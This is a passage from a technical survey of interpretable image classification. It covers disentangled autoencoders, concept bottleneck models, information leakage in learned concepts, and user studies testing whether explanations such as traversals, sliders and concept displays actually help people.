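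An encoder that needs the disease label as input can't be used to predict the disease. CLAP therefore trains two encoders, one that receives the image and its labels and one that receives only the image, and connects both to the same decoder. Because the decoder must reconstruct the image from either encoder's codes, the image-only encoder learns the same axes as the other. After training, a linear classifier makes predictions from the image-only encoder's core dimensions.

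A further penalty makes each core dimension matter to both the decoder and the classifier or to neither. When Taeb and colleagues removed it, the model used some dimensions to draw the image and others to predict the label. Traversing a dimension used only for drawing changes the image clearly, but the change is irrelevant to the prediction.

CLAP provably recovers the core factors up to order and scale and predicts as well as possible, assuming unlimited data, a sufficiently regular decoder, enough latent dimensions and an optimal classifier that is simple. On three synthetic data sets, accuracy was above 0.99 and the traversals matched the known factors. Recovery was worse when the data had only one label, as expected, since the method relies on variation between labels.

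On chest X-rays with 14 disease labels, CLAP reached an accuracy of 0.903, compared with 0.898 for CCVAE, a similar model without the guarantee. In CLAP, one dimension changed the shape of the heart and another the shape of the lungs, whereas in CCVAE the two changed together. Lung shape had more weight for infiltration (dense material in the lungs) than for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), which makes medical sense. But people chose these names by looking at traversals, and there are no known factors to check them against. The accuracy is hard to judge without the frequency of each disease, because a model that always predicts "absent" is usually right when a disease is rare.

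A logistic classifier is readable only if it has few inputs. In *Learning disentangled representations for explainable chest X-ray classification using Dirichlet VAEs*, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2023) trained four such classifiers, for "no finding", "lung opacity", "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lungs) and "support devices", on a code with 1,024 dimensions. Their prior is a Dirichlet distribution rather than a bell curve, so the values in a code are never negative and add up to 1. They set the prior so that most values are close to 0, hoping that each disease would then affect only a few dimensions.

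The explanation uses only the dimension to which the classifier's output is most sensitive for a given image, because 1,024 weights are too many for a person to read. The researchers vary that dimension and mark the pixels that change. For pleural effusion, the changes were mostly in the lower lungs, where radiologists look for it. In a model with an ordinary Gaussian prior, the changes spread over the whole image. Varying some dimensions also revealed unwanted influences, such as text printed on the X-ray, the position of the shoulders and the patient's sex. In one case, the classifier apparently mistook gas in the digestive system for an opacity in the lungs.

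An area under the curve of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking. It was between 0.75 and 0.87 with the Dirichlet prior and between 0.74 and 0.87 with the Gaussian one, so the Dirichlet prior made the traversals more localised without reducing performance. Harkness and colleagues judged by eye how well the dimensions were separated, and they left out images with several labels to make the traversals easier to interpret. A single traversal cannot show whether the other 1,023 dimensions also mattered to a prediction.

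A much shorter code is easier to read, but it may not contain the terms that experts use. The tutorial *Skin Lesion Classification using Dermoscopic Images*, written for IBM's AI Explainability 360 toolkit, trains a ten-dimensional DIP-VAE on 10,000 pictures of skin lesions. Dermatologists first check asymmetry, border, colour and diameter. In the tutorial's traversals, one dimension appears to follow diameter, another appears to follow asymmetry, and three appear to follow the border. No dimension is named "colour". A classifier on this code could still use colour through the unnamed dimensions, but its explanation would not name it.

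### The concept bottleneck

If people can label the concepts, the designers can choose the dimensions in advance. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) take an ordinary image classifier, resize one of its layers to have one number per concept, and train each number to predict its concept. The part before this layer, $g$, turns the image into concepts, and the part after it, $f$, turns the concepts into an answer. Users need concept labels only during training.

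There are three ways to train the two parts:

- **Independent.** $g$ learns to predict the concepts from images, and $f$ learns to predict the answer from the true concepts. In use, $f$ receives the predictions of $g$.
- **Sequential.** $g$ learns first, and $f$ then learns from the predictions of $g$, including its errors.
- **Joint.** Both learn together by minimising

$$\sum_i \Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\,y_i\big) + \lambda\sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),\,c_{ij}\big)\Big]$$

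where $L_Y$ measures errors in the answer, $L_{C_j}$ measures errors in concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter.

With independent training, $f$ receives no wrong or uncertain concepts as input until it is in use, a drawback that *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) points out. Joint training improves accuracy by letting the model adjust its version of the concepts, but this can change what the concepts mean.

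Koh and colleagues tested the designs on two tasks. The first was to grade arthritis on a four-level scale from 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second was to identify 200 bird species from 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. Lower numbers are better throughout, and those for the knees are root mean square errors:

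| Model | Arthritis grade | Bird species wrong | Knee concepts | Bird concepts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 | 9.3% |

The bottleneck did not raise the error on the X-rays, but it raised the error on the birds by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The concept errors for the standard networks come from linear probes trained on their activations. These errors show that a network trained only to predict the answer may not contain the concepts in a form that is easy to extract.

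Two details limit what the table shows about readability. The bird model computed its answer with a single linear layer, which one can read like the formula above, but the knee model used a three-layer network, so a user can see its concepts without seeing how they combine. The researchers also gave every bird of a species the same attributes. If most crows in the data had black wings, they labelled every crow as having black wings, even when the photograph hid the wings. This rewards a model for recognising the species first and inferring the attributes from it.

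The main practical advantage is that people can intervene on the concepts. If a radiologist sees that the supposed bone spur is an image artefact, she can set the concept to "absent" and let $f$ recompute the grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy rose well beyond that of a standard model. A network that predicts concepts as a side task had the lowest error on the birds, 16.2%, but editing its concepts does not change its answer, because the answer does not depend on them.

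An intervention, like an edit to an image, changes the model's output, not the world. In Koh and colleagues' example, correcting the model's value for swelling can improve the predicted grade, but reducing the patient's swelling would not cure the arthritis.

How well interventions work also depends on how the model was trained. According to *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), joint training gives higher accuracy before any intervention but makes interventions less effective. One reason may be that a jointly trained concept encodes information that its name doesn't describe.

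### Information in the decimals

Suppose a model should accept only large blue shapes, but its only concept is "large". Half of the shapes are large, and within each size, half are blue and half are red. Someone told only that a shape is large would have to guess whether to accept it.

Joint training can get around this. The encoder could learn to give large blue shapes a probability of 0.99 for "large", large red ones 0.91 and small ones 0.05. The concept is correct every time when these are rounded to yes or no. But if the second part of the model computes the score as 100 × (probability − 0.95), large blue shapes get 4 and large red ones −4, which correspond to probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 for "accept". The exact probability for "large" also encodes the shape's colour, which is leakage. The explanation "accepted because it is large" would therefore be false.

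It also makes interventions unreliable, because a user can change the model's decision just by agreeing with a concept it predicted. A user who confirms that a large red shape is large would change the concept's value from 0.91 to 1. The score would then rise from −4 to 5, and the model would accept the shape.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) uses mutual information to describe two forms of leakage. In task leakage, the predicted concept gives more information about the answer than the true concept does. In the example, the true concept gives 0.31 bits about the answer and the predicted one gives 0.81, so the leak is 0.5 bits. In inter-concept leakage, the predicted concept gives more information about another concept than the true one does. In the example, the true value of "large" gives no information about colour, but the predicted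 value gives 0.5 bits.

Rounding the concepts to 0 or 1 before computing the answer would remove the leak in this example. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this an ad hoc remedy. Rounding also discards uncertainty, such as a probability of 0.55 for a blurred bone spur. Independent training prevents $f$ from learning to use the decimals, because $f$ trains only on true values. Sequential training doesn't reward leaks, but they can still happen by accident. If red shapes are harder to measure, their probabilities will be lower, and $f$ can learn to exploit the difference.

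High concept accuracy is therefore no protection, and detecting leakage takes a separate test. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) describes one that needs only the usual labels:

1. Train a bottleneck model with a single concept.
2. Train a simple model that predicts the answer from the true value of that concept.
3. Compare their accuracy on new images. If the bottleneck model does better, it has information that the concept does not contain.

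In the example, the simple model would be right 75% of the time by rejecting everything, and the leaking model would be right 100% of the time. In the 2021 experiments, jointly trained models predicted better than the true concept did, while independently and sequentially trained models did about as well as the true concept.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) extends the idea to the whole bottleneck with a score called LEAK. It compares the learned concepts with the true ones, adding concepts in order from least to most correlated with the answer. Starting with nearly irrelevant concepts makes leaks easier to see. LEAK is the average amount by which the learned concepts do better than the true ones, or zero if they never do. In one illustration, a model that classifies people as male stores the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

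One can also estimate the mutual information directly. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, did so on synthetic data and found that the stability of the estimate depended on the classifier used. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, was the most reliable.

A low score needs checking too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage for four architectures trained on discovered concepts:

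| Architecture | Task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding (a list of numbers per concept) | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The embedding model leaked more than the plain bottleneck, as expected, because each of its concepts has more room for other information. The energy-based model scored almost zero because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so its concepts are clean but don't explain the answer. Each architecture was trained only once, so small differences between the scores mean little.

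### Rejecting unfamiliar images

Leakage can also appear when a model is given images unlike those in its training data. In a 2021 experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, a model learned concepts for the handwritten digits 4 and 5 from images of those digits only. The two concept values helped classify all the other digits as odd or even, although they should contain no information about those digits.

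Marconato, Passerini and Teso, in *Glance Nets* (2022), explain this as a shift between training and use. Some factors stay fixed in training but vary later, and the learned concepts respond to them because those factors are statistically related to the ones that varied in training. Better labels for 4 and 5 cannot help, since nothing in the training data defines how the concepts should respond to an 8.

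GlanceNet combines a beta-VAE with a linear classifier. Concept labels determine what some of the dimensions represent, much as in few-label training, and only these dimensions reach the classifier. The others are used only to reconstruct the image. The prior has a separate bell curve for each class.

The GlanceNet also detects inputs that belong to none of the known classes, which is called open-set recognition. It rejects an image if its code lies too far from the centre of every class, or if the decoder reconstructs it too poorly. The researchers set both limits so that about 95% of the training images pass.

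They repeated the digit experiment and added one with dSprites, where position hardly varied in training but determined the answer in the test. They measured leakage as twice the difference between the accuracy and 50%, so an accuracy of 64% means a leakage of 28%. Rejected images received a random answer.

| Model | Leakage, digits | Leakage, dSprites |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | about 28% | 80% |
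| GlanceNet without rejection | about 30% | 98% |
| GlanceNet | about 2% | negligible |

Disentanglement alone did not help. The improvement came from rejection, which caught about 85% of the unfamiliar digits. So the concepts still contain the extra information, but the model does not use them on images it rejects as unfamiliar. This is sensible, but it does not prevent the leak in the earlier example, where the large red shapes are familiar images and would pass both checks.

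The disentangled code improved the match between dimensions and concepts. Marconato and colleagues compared the two designs on dSprites, images of a robot arm and CelebA, with concept labels for between 1% and 100% of the images. GlanceNets had better alignment in 13 of 15 cases and similar accuracy in 14. The difference in alignment was up to 15% on dSprites, at least 8% on the robot arm and almost 8% on CelebA with full labels. With labels for only 1% of the CelebA faces, neither design aligned well.

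### When the list of concepts is incomplete

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is worth having. A model without "scales" among its concepts cannot identify reptiles reliably unless information about scales gets through some other way. Concept lists are rarely complete, since labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. On the bird photographs, models that restrict leakage lost more accuracy than others as the number of concepts fell.

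Using a language model or another automatic method to propose concepts reduces the labelling. But Espinosa Zarlenga notes that models built this way still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, so their concept lists are also incomplete. The approach needs concepts that people can describe in words, and a large pretrained model that can recognise them even in specialised images.

He calls leakage benign if the model still predicts accurately and responds properly to corrections. To encourage benign leakage, he proposes that the training objective include the model's prediction error when all the concepts are set to their true values. In the example with large blue shapes, this would penalise the model whenever entering the true value of "large" made it accept a red shape.

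This answers the objection about interventions better than the one about explanations. Espinosa Zarlenga replies to the objection about explanations that no model can fully explain its predictions if its list of concepts is incomplete, whether or not the model leaks. But a model without leakage computes its answer from the listed concepts, so a user can follow the calculation even if the answer is often wrong. Leakage hides part of the calculation under another concept's name.

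Some designs put the extra information in separate, unnamed dimensions instead. Espinosa Zarlenga counts this as leakage too, but it lets an explanation show how much the unnamed dimensions contribute. For example, a linear formula could show that "scales" contributed 0.3, "four legs" 0.2 and unnamed features 1.5, so a user would know that the named concepts account for only a quarter of the total.

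### Concepts made of several dimensions

GlanceNets give each concept its own dimension. Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024) object in *CoLiDR* that concepts and factors often differ. "Black hair" and "black beard" share a colour, and "attractive" depends on many properties. If each concept had a separate dimension, the code could not represent what the concepts have in common.

CoLiDR therefore adds a stage. A beta-VAE first learns 64 dimensions for synthetic images, or 512 for photographs, without using labels. A small network rescales each dimension separately, and each concept is a weighted sum of the results. A linear formula then turns the labelled concepts into an answer. A second set of networks converts the concepts back into the original dimensions, and training penalises any mismatch, which discourages the model from losing the structure of those dimensions when it forms the concepts.

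| | Shapes (dSprites) | Rooms | CelebA | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: concept bottleneck | 0.924 | 0.913 | 0.828 | 0.531 |
| Accuracy: GlanceNet | 0.931 | 0.915 | 0.814 | 0.517 |
| Accuracy: CoLiDR | 0.929 | 0.916 | 0.828 | 0.521 |
| Concept error: concept bottleneck | 0.068 | 0.091 | 0.038 | 0.33 |
| Concept error: GlanceNet | 0.070 | 0.091 | 0.038 | 0.44 |
| Concept error: CoLiDR | 0.069 | 0.091 | 0.038 | 0.36 |

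The three designs performed almost equally well, except on the animal photographs, where the plain bottleneck had the fewest concept errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the cluttered backgrounds and smaller number of images made these photographs hard to disentangle.

The clearest difference was in which parts of the image each method used for a concept. For simple concepts in CelebA, heat maps for CoLiDR's two most important dimensions had an overlap score of 0.74 with the correct region, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.31 for the plain bottleneck. This suggests that CoLiDR relied less on unrelated parts of the face.

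However, the extra stage does not deepen every explanation. Labels define the concepts, but the beta-VAE learns the underlying dimensions without labels, so their meanings are not fixed. A user can therefore trust "black hair raised the score" more than any explanation of which dimensions make up black hair.

### Separate skills in racing drivers

The same design can also predict behaviour. *Disentangled Skill Representations for Predictive Human Modeling* (Schrum, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) describes SAIL, which predicts how a person will drive in a racing simulator from a code for that person's skill. The code has a separate block for each of six subskills, including vehicle handling, control of gaze and knowledge of racing technique. SAIL uses the code to blend typical novice and expert driving at each point on the track, and the blend is its prediction. The data covered 1,545 laps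 by 95 drivers.

To keep the blocks separate, training swaps them between people. If driver A receives driver B's block for vehicle handling, the predicted driving must produce B's score on a handling test. No real lap exists for this mixture, so training checks the swap only against the test score.

Schrum and colleagues use three measures that would also suit an image classifier with named dimensions:

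- **Match to a metric.** How well does each block predict its own test scores, compared with the scores for other subskills?
- **Selective change.** When someone swaps one block, how much of the change in behaviour is in the features that belong to that subskill?
- **Influence on the output.** How much does changing a block affect its expected feature, compared with changing the other blocks?

Higher is better for all three, and the brackets contain standard errors:

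| Racing | Match to a metric | Selective change | Influence on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL | 3.25 (0.79) | 0.93 (0.06) | 2.11 (0.46) |
| SAIL without swaps | 1.24 (0.08) | 0.89 (0.10) | 1.76 (0.19) |
| Autoencoder with the same test scores | 2.40 (0.17) | 0.63 (0.03) | 1.56 (0.28) |
| Beta-VAE | 1.12 (0.11) | 0.63 (0.03) | 1.86 (0.23) |

The autoencoder shows why one measure is not enough. Its blocks matched their test scores fairly well, but changing a block also changed much else. Schrum and colleagues credit the swaps with improving all three measures, but the evidence is good only for the match between blocks and test scores, because the other two differences are smaller than the standard errors. The prediction error was 2.75 with or without the swaps.

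On a smaller set of baseball swings from 13 players, SAIL also scored highest on all three measures, but the methods barely differed on selective change, with scores between 0.13 and 0.15. A professional coach's ratings of 22 other drivers had a rank correlation of 0.81 with SAIL's estimates. This supports the estimates of overall skill, but the comparison did not test agreement on the separate subskills.

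### Compared with explaining an existing model

Explaining a model already in use still requires post hoc attribution. A bottleneck model trained to imitate it may reach the same answers for different reasons, so its explanations may not apply to the original. Semantic Shapley values also let an analyst add a dimension later without retraining the classifier.

Building a new model to predict through the dimensions makes the most sense when experts already agree on a short list of concepts, as radiologists do for arthritis. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the arthritis task, and a doctor could correct the model's mistakes. The approach makes less sense for tasks like the bird photographs. Labelling each picture separately for 112 attributes would take about 1.3 million judgements, and the model still made more mistakes than a standard network.

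Both approaches leave part of the path from image to answer unexplained. The formula may show that "bone spur" raised the arthritis grade, but not why the encoder found a bone spur in the X-ray. One can apply post hoc methods to that step by treating the concept as the prediction to be explained. If the attribution points to a hospital's printed label on the X-ray instead of the bone, "bone spur" is the wrong name for that dimension, even though its weight in the formula is still arithmetically correct.

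## Showing the explanation to people and testing whether it helps

A correct attribution is useful only if people draw the right conclusions from it. This depends partly on how it is displayed, and several displays that looked convincing to their designers have helped users less than expected.

### Bars, traversals and sliders

The most compact display is a bar chart with one bar per dimension. In the earlier Shapley example, hue gets a bar of 0.30 and brightness one of 0.20. Together they add up to the difference between the average prediction, 0.30, and the prediction for this shape, 0.80. If the chart leaves out the average, a reader cannot work out the prediction from the bars.

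The bars also depend on which images the average comes from. Suppose the analyst compares the same shape only with shapes that are equally bright but vary in hue as usual. The average is then 0.40, hue gets the remaining 0.40, and brightness gets nothing. Both charts are correct, but a reader who doesn't know the comparison group could conclude that the classifier ignores brightness.

When a code is long, a chart that shows only the longest bars can leave out more than half of the total contribution. For example, a chart for 30 dimensions might show only the top three, at 0.10, 0.08 and 0.06. If the other 27 dimensions contribute 0.01 each, they add up to 0.27, more than the three visible bars together. A bar for "everything else" would reveal this, ideally with separate totals for positive and negative contributions so that they don't cancel. Showing every bar is not always practical. *The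 Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study whose participants preferred to see at most 32 concepts.

If a dimension labelled "age" also adds glasses, the reader can't see this from a bar with that label. A short latent traversal beside the bar, showing images decoded at several values of the dimension, lets the reader check the name. The traversal should start from the image being explained and give the model's prediction under each picture, because otherwise it shows only how the decoder draws the property. Exaggerated traversals are easier to read, but if the prediction changes only at values that are rare in the data, the reader learns little about the model's predictions on real images.

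The layout of the pictures also affects how well people understand a dimension. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that people had trouble with traversals of horizontal position, in which the shape moved in the same direction as the row of pictures, but answered questions about vertical position almost perfectly.

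A slider avoids this by showing the change over time. As the user moves one dimension, the image and the prediction update, which can reveal a threshold where the decision flips. But a slider shows the effect of a dimension only at the current values of the others, and it lets people create combinations that never occur in the data. Sliders also work badly for some properties. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, criticise the sliders in Furby and colleagues' card-game study because they let participants set a yes-or-no concept, such as whether the dealer's cards were worth 10, to a value in between.

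### Rebuilding a target image

Ross and colleagues used sliders to test whether people understand the dimensions themselves. In their task, interactive reconstruction, a participant sees a starting image and a target, and moves the sliders until the two match. Someone who knows which slider controls size and which controls rotation can do this in a few moves instead of having to experiment.

For the dSprites shapes, a match meant that at least 90% of the pixels that were white in either image were white in both. For example, if two shapes have 100 white pixels each and share 95 of them, the agreement is 95 out of 105, or 90.5%, which counts as a match. Participants could skip a target after 30 seconds of active effort. The researchers recorded how many targets people reached, how long they took, how far they moved the sliders and how large the error was along the way. Participants also rated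 the difficulty from 1 to 7.

Besides dSprites, the study used Sinelines, a set of curves that each add a straight line to a sine wave. Both sets have five known factors. For each set, 15 paid online workers tried an ordinary autoencoder, a variational autoencoder and a model whose sliders were the true factors:

| Data and model | DCI disentanglement | Mutual information gap | Targets reached | Difficulty |
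|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes: ordinary autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 6.9 |
| Shapes: variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 6.2 |
| Shapes: true factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Curves: ordinary autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Curves: variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Curves: true factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

On both data sets, participants reached more targets with models that had higher disentanglement scores, though each set had only three models. The scores did not predict how hard people would find a model. Both variational autoencoders had a DCI score of 0.40, but participants rated the one for curves about as easy as the true factors and the one for shapes nearly as hard as the ordinary autoencoder. In a small pilot, one participant noticed that two of the sliders for shapes moved the object diagonally, as rotated axes would.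 Even with perfectly disentangled sliders, people missed a quarter of the shape targets.

The researchers also tried a simpler quiz, in which other workers compared an image with examples and guessed whether one hidden dimension was low, medium or high. For the curves, workers were right 81% of the time with the ordinary autoencoder and only 65% with the true factors. People could match pictures by eye without understanding the dimension, and some true factors were unfair to ask about because, for example, a rotation near 0 degrees looks the same as one near 360. A model that nobody understands can therefore score higher on a quiz about single dimensions than a model that people do understand.

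Handwritten digits have no known factors from which to compute disentanglement scores, so only the human results rank the models. With five dimensions and 15 workers per model, participants reached 38% of the targets with the ordinary autoencoder, 40% with the variational autoencoder, 51% with InfoGAN, 62% with the β-TCVAE and 73% with a β-TCVAE that had used labels to put the digit's identity in its own dimension. Going from five dimensions to ten barely changed the results for the labelled model (71%) or the ordinary autoencoder (35%). The true gap at ten dimensions is probably larger, because Ross and colleagues excluded people who reached no target, which left 88% of participants for the labelled model but only 42% for the autoencoder.

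Ten students also did the digit task while thinking aloud, and could type in names for the sliders. They called one dimension of the β-TCVAE "thickness", "closedness", "0-1" and "2-0". Their names matched more often for the labelled model. One student said of the β-TCVAE that you can know what you mean without having an agreed word for it, which suggests that people can use a dimension they cannot name.

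This task doesn't involve a classifier. Good results mean that people understand what the sliders do to an image. They need this to understand an explanation, but it doesn't ensure that they will understand a prediction.

### Finding out what a classifier relies on

In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) directly tested people's understanding of the classifier. They drew two kinds of abstract animal out of blocks: "Peeky", with one pair of legs moved inwards, and "Stretchy", with that pair moved outwards. Where the two kinds' leg positions overlapped, the researchers made colour informative by making red animals more often Stretchies and blue ones more often Peekies. The shape of the blocks was also correlated with leg position, but the background and the animal's posture were unrelated to its kind.

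The researchers measured how much the trained classifier relied on each property by redrawing animals with only that property changed. Changing the legs flipped 41.7% of its predictions, colour 7.1%, block shape 3.9% and background 2.6%. Changes to colour and block shape moved the score in a fairly consistent direction, while changes to the background moved it at random.

Each participant saw one of three displays:

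- **Sorted grid.** Fifty images in five columns, from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy according to the classifier. This was the baseline, and it requires nothing but the model's outputs.
- **Counterfactuals.** Rows in which one animal gradually changes as the classifier's score changes.
- **Concepts.** Example images with highlighted regions, for five concepts that an algorithm had extracted from the network's activations.

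The counterfactuals were exact because the classifier was an invertible network. It turns an image $x$ into features $\varphi(x)$ and computes a linear score with weights $w$. The changed image is

$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}\left(\varphi(x) + \alpha w\right),$$

and its score differs from the original by $\alpha\|w\|^2$. No separate decoder is involved, so there is no decoder error.

Participants judged whether each of five properties was relevant to the classifier. The researchers registered their hypotheses and main statistical tests in advance, and a preliminary study with 50 people confirmed that the grid left room for improvement, as only 49% found the colour bias with it. The main study had 240 participants, of whom 192 remained after the researchers removed those who had misunderstood the task or copied their answers. The percentages of correct judgements were:

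| Property | Sorted grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs (relevant) | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape (relevant) | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| All five | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

Overall, the counterfactuals were not significantly better than the grid (p = 0.44). They helped people find the colour bias but misled some of them about the background. When the researchers measured the generated images, the background had changed by 0.045 on average, compared with 0.440 for colour. Twenty-one participants noticed the change, and twelve of them concluded that the background was relevant. A small side effect of an edit was thus enough to produce a false explanation. (The scoring is a little harsh here, since changing the background did flip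 a few predictions.)

Participants who saw the concepts did worse than guessing. Highlighted regions cannot distinguish an animal's colour from the shape of its blocks, and many participants expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently. This is strong evidence against showing concepts as highlighted regions, but weaker evidence about named dimensions, which no group in the study saw. The counterfactuals changed legs, colour and shape all at once, and participants might have done better with a display that changed them one at a time.

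Anyone who claims that an explanation helps users should therefore compare it with a sorted grid of images. Without that comparison, 84.5% would have looked like a clear success. Sixt and colleagues also object to tests in which people only recognise a property in a series of images, because such tests don't measure insight into the model. This objection also applies to StylEx's animation test.

### DISCOVER and the embryo experts

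Lay participants cannot judge whether a dimension matches a medical property. In a study of in vitro fertilisation, Oded Rotem, Assaf Zaritsky and colleagues had embryo experts interpret the dimensions behind a classifier that rated how good embryos looked in images. Ben-Gurion University of the Negev reports that the classifier performed like a human expert but did not show which features it used.

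*DISentangled Counterfactual Visual interpretER (DISCOVER) generalizes to natural images* (Rotem and Zaritsky, 2024) describes a method that trains an autoencoder for a classifier that has already been trained. The rebuilt images should look realistic and get the same classifier score as the originals. The autoencoder's dimensions should be uncorrelated with each other, and some should correlate with the classifier score. The analyst then ranks the dimensions by their correlation with the score, exaggerates one at a time and marks the parts of the image that change, so that an expert can name the property each one represents.

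Americans for BGU, an organisation that supports the university, reports that the work used thousands of embryos from AIVF, an Israeli start-up, and characterised the features that mattered most to the classifier. This supports the claim that experts can recognise some of what the classifier responds to. The classifier rates visual quality, so its reliance on those features does not establish that they make a birth more likely. Experts' ability to recognise the features also does not show that seeing the explanation will help embryologists choose better embryos or catch the classifier's mistakes.

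AIVF also supplied the embryologists who examined the embryos, so experts elsewhere might read the same images differently. *Investigating discrepancies in accuracy, agreement and interpretability for single-frame embryo classification tasks* notes that visual assessments of embryos vary between clinics, protocols and operators.

Rotem and Zaritsky later applied DISCOVER to photographs of pets and people and named the dimensions themselves. For a classifier of cats and dogs, the three dimensions most correlated with the score appeared to be the size of the nose, the muzzle area and the size of the face. For a classifier of men and women, they were the cheeks and jawline, the eyebrows and hair, and the eyes, which became darker towards "female". The darker eyes could also be make-up, and a few example traversals are not enough to rule that out.

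### Concepts as a second opinion

More recent studies have tested whether concepts improve people's decisions. Furby and colleagues showed ten skin images each to 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology, along with advice from a concept bottleneck model that was right on seven of the ten. Participants could change the predicted concepts with sliders. Accuracy was 78.6% for those who used the sliders and 78.0% for those who didn't, a difference far too small to mean anything with 12 people.

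On images where someone had moved a slider, the participants' answers agreed with the model's original prediction 65.6% of the time, compared with 81.8% on the other images. The researchers read this as a sign that sliders help people calibrate their trust. Another explanation is that people moved the sliders when they already disagreed with the model.

In a second experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from either an accurate model or a less accurate one. Their moves were correct this often:

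| What participants had | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Advice and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Advice, concepts and sliders, used | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Advice, concepts and sliders, not used | 86.6% | 75.7% |

Concepts without sliders raised accuracy slightly (p = 0.042 in a one-sided test). Using the sliders made people agree with the model more often but did not significantly improve their moves, which Furby and colleagues take as a sign of misplaced trust. Each of the eight groups had only 13 members, so the percentages for each group are rough.

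Bogani and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 705 participants in two studies. One group classified emails as fraudulent or legitimate, using somewhat subjective concepts such as "time pressure". The other distinguished two species of sparrow by visible features such as a striped chest. Each participant judged ten items, and the model was wrong on two of them.

| Support | Emails | Sparrows | Sparrows, model right |
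|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% | 85% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% |

In both studies, people who saw concepts did significantly better than people with no support, but not significantly better than people who saw only the label. The model alone would have scored 80%.

The evidence on over-reliance is mixed. When the model misjudged an email, people shown only its label were right 55% of the time and those shown fixed concepts 68% (p = 0.047), so the concepts apparently helped people reject wrong labels. In the sparrow task, people did significantly better than with no support only on images the model had classified correctly.

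About a third of the people who could edit the concepts never did. When the researchers excluded them, accuracy with editable concepts rose to 86% for the sparrows, significantly higher than with the label alone (p = 0.049). This comparison is less reliable than the original, since people who choose to use the controls may be more motivated. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference for the emails. They conclude that concepts help most when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to see and people actually use the controls.

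### An acceptance test

None of these studies showed participants a chart of semantic Shapley values, so anyone who plans to use such a chart will have to test it. A reasonable test checks whether participants can predict the model's output on new cases, find a planted bias and notice when an explanation is wrong. The participants should be people like those who will use the explanations. Half of them, chosen at random, should see only images and predictions, as in the sorted grid.

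Researchers could test prediction by having participants study 20 explained images and then predict the model's answers for 20 new ones. If the model accepts half of the new images, someone who guesses will predict 15 or more correctly only about once in 50 attempts. The new images should include many that the model gets wrong, because otherwise people can do well just by knowing the right answers. If the model is right 80% of the time, a person who always gave the correct answer would predict its output 80% of the time without understanding the model.

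To plant a bias, the designers train a classifier on data in which, say, brightness is spuriously correlated with the class. They then change brightness alone to confirm that the classifier learned to use it. Some participants should see explanations of a classifier without the bias. If 80% of participants report a brightness bias in the biased classifier but 60% also report one in the unbiased classifier, the explanation mainly makes people suspicious.

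Researchers can easily create wrong explanations by swapping the names of two dimensions or showing the bars for a different image. If participants accept 90% of the correct explanations and 85% of the altered ones, they are hardly checking them. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) gives reason to expect this result, citing earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible-sounding text explanations without examining them closely. Participants may also accept altered explanations because a bar chart on its own contains nothing that would expose a swapped name, whereas a traversal or a slider gives them a way to check.

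The designers should set the pass marks before collecting data. Sixt and colleagues estimate that comparing one display with their baseline would cost about £1,400, a modest sum compared with the harm that relying on a misleading explanation could cause. A display that passes the bias test but fails the test on wrong explanations can still be useful to developers, who can check a suspicion by experimenting on the model. It would be a poor choice for a doctor who must make a decision about one patient and has no time to experiment.
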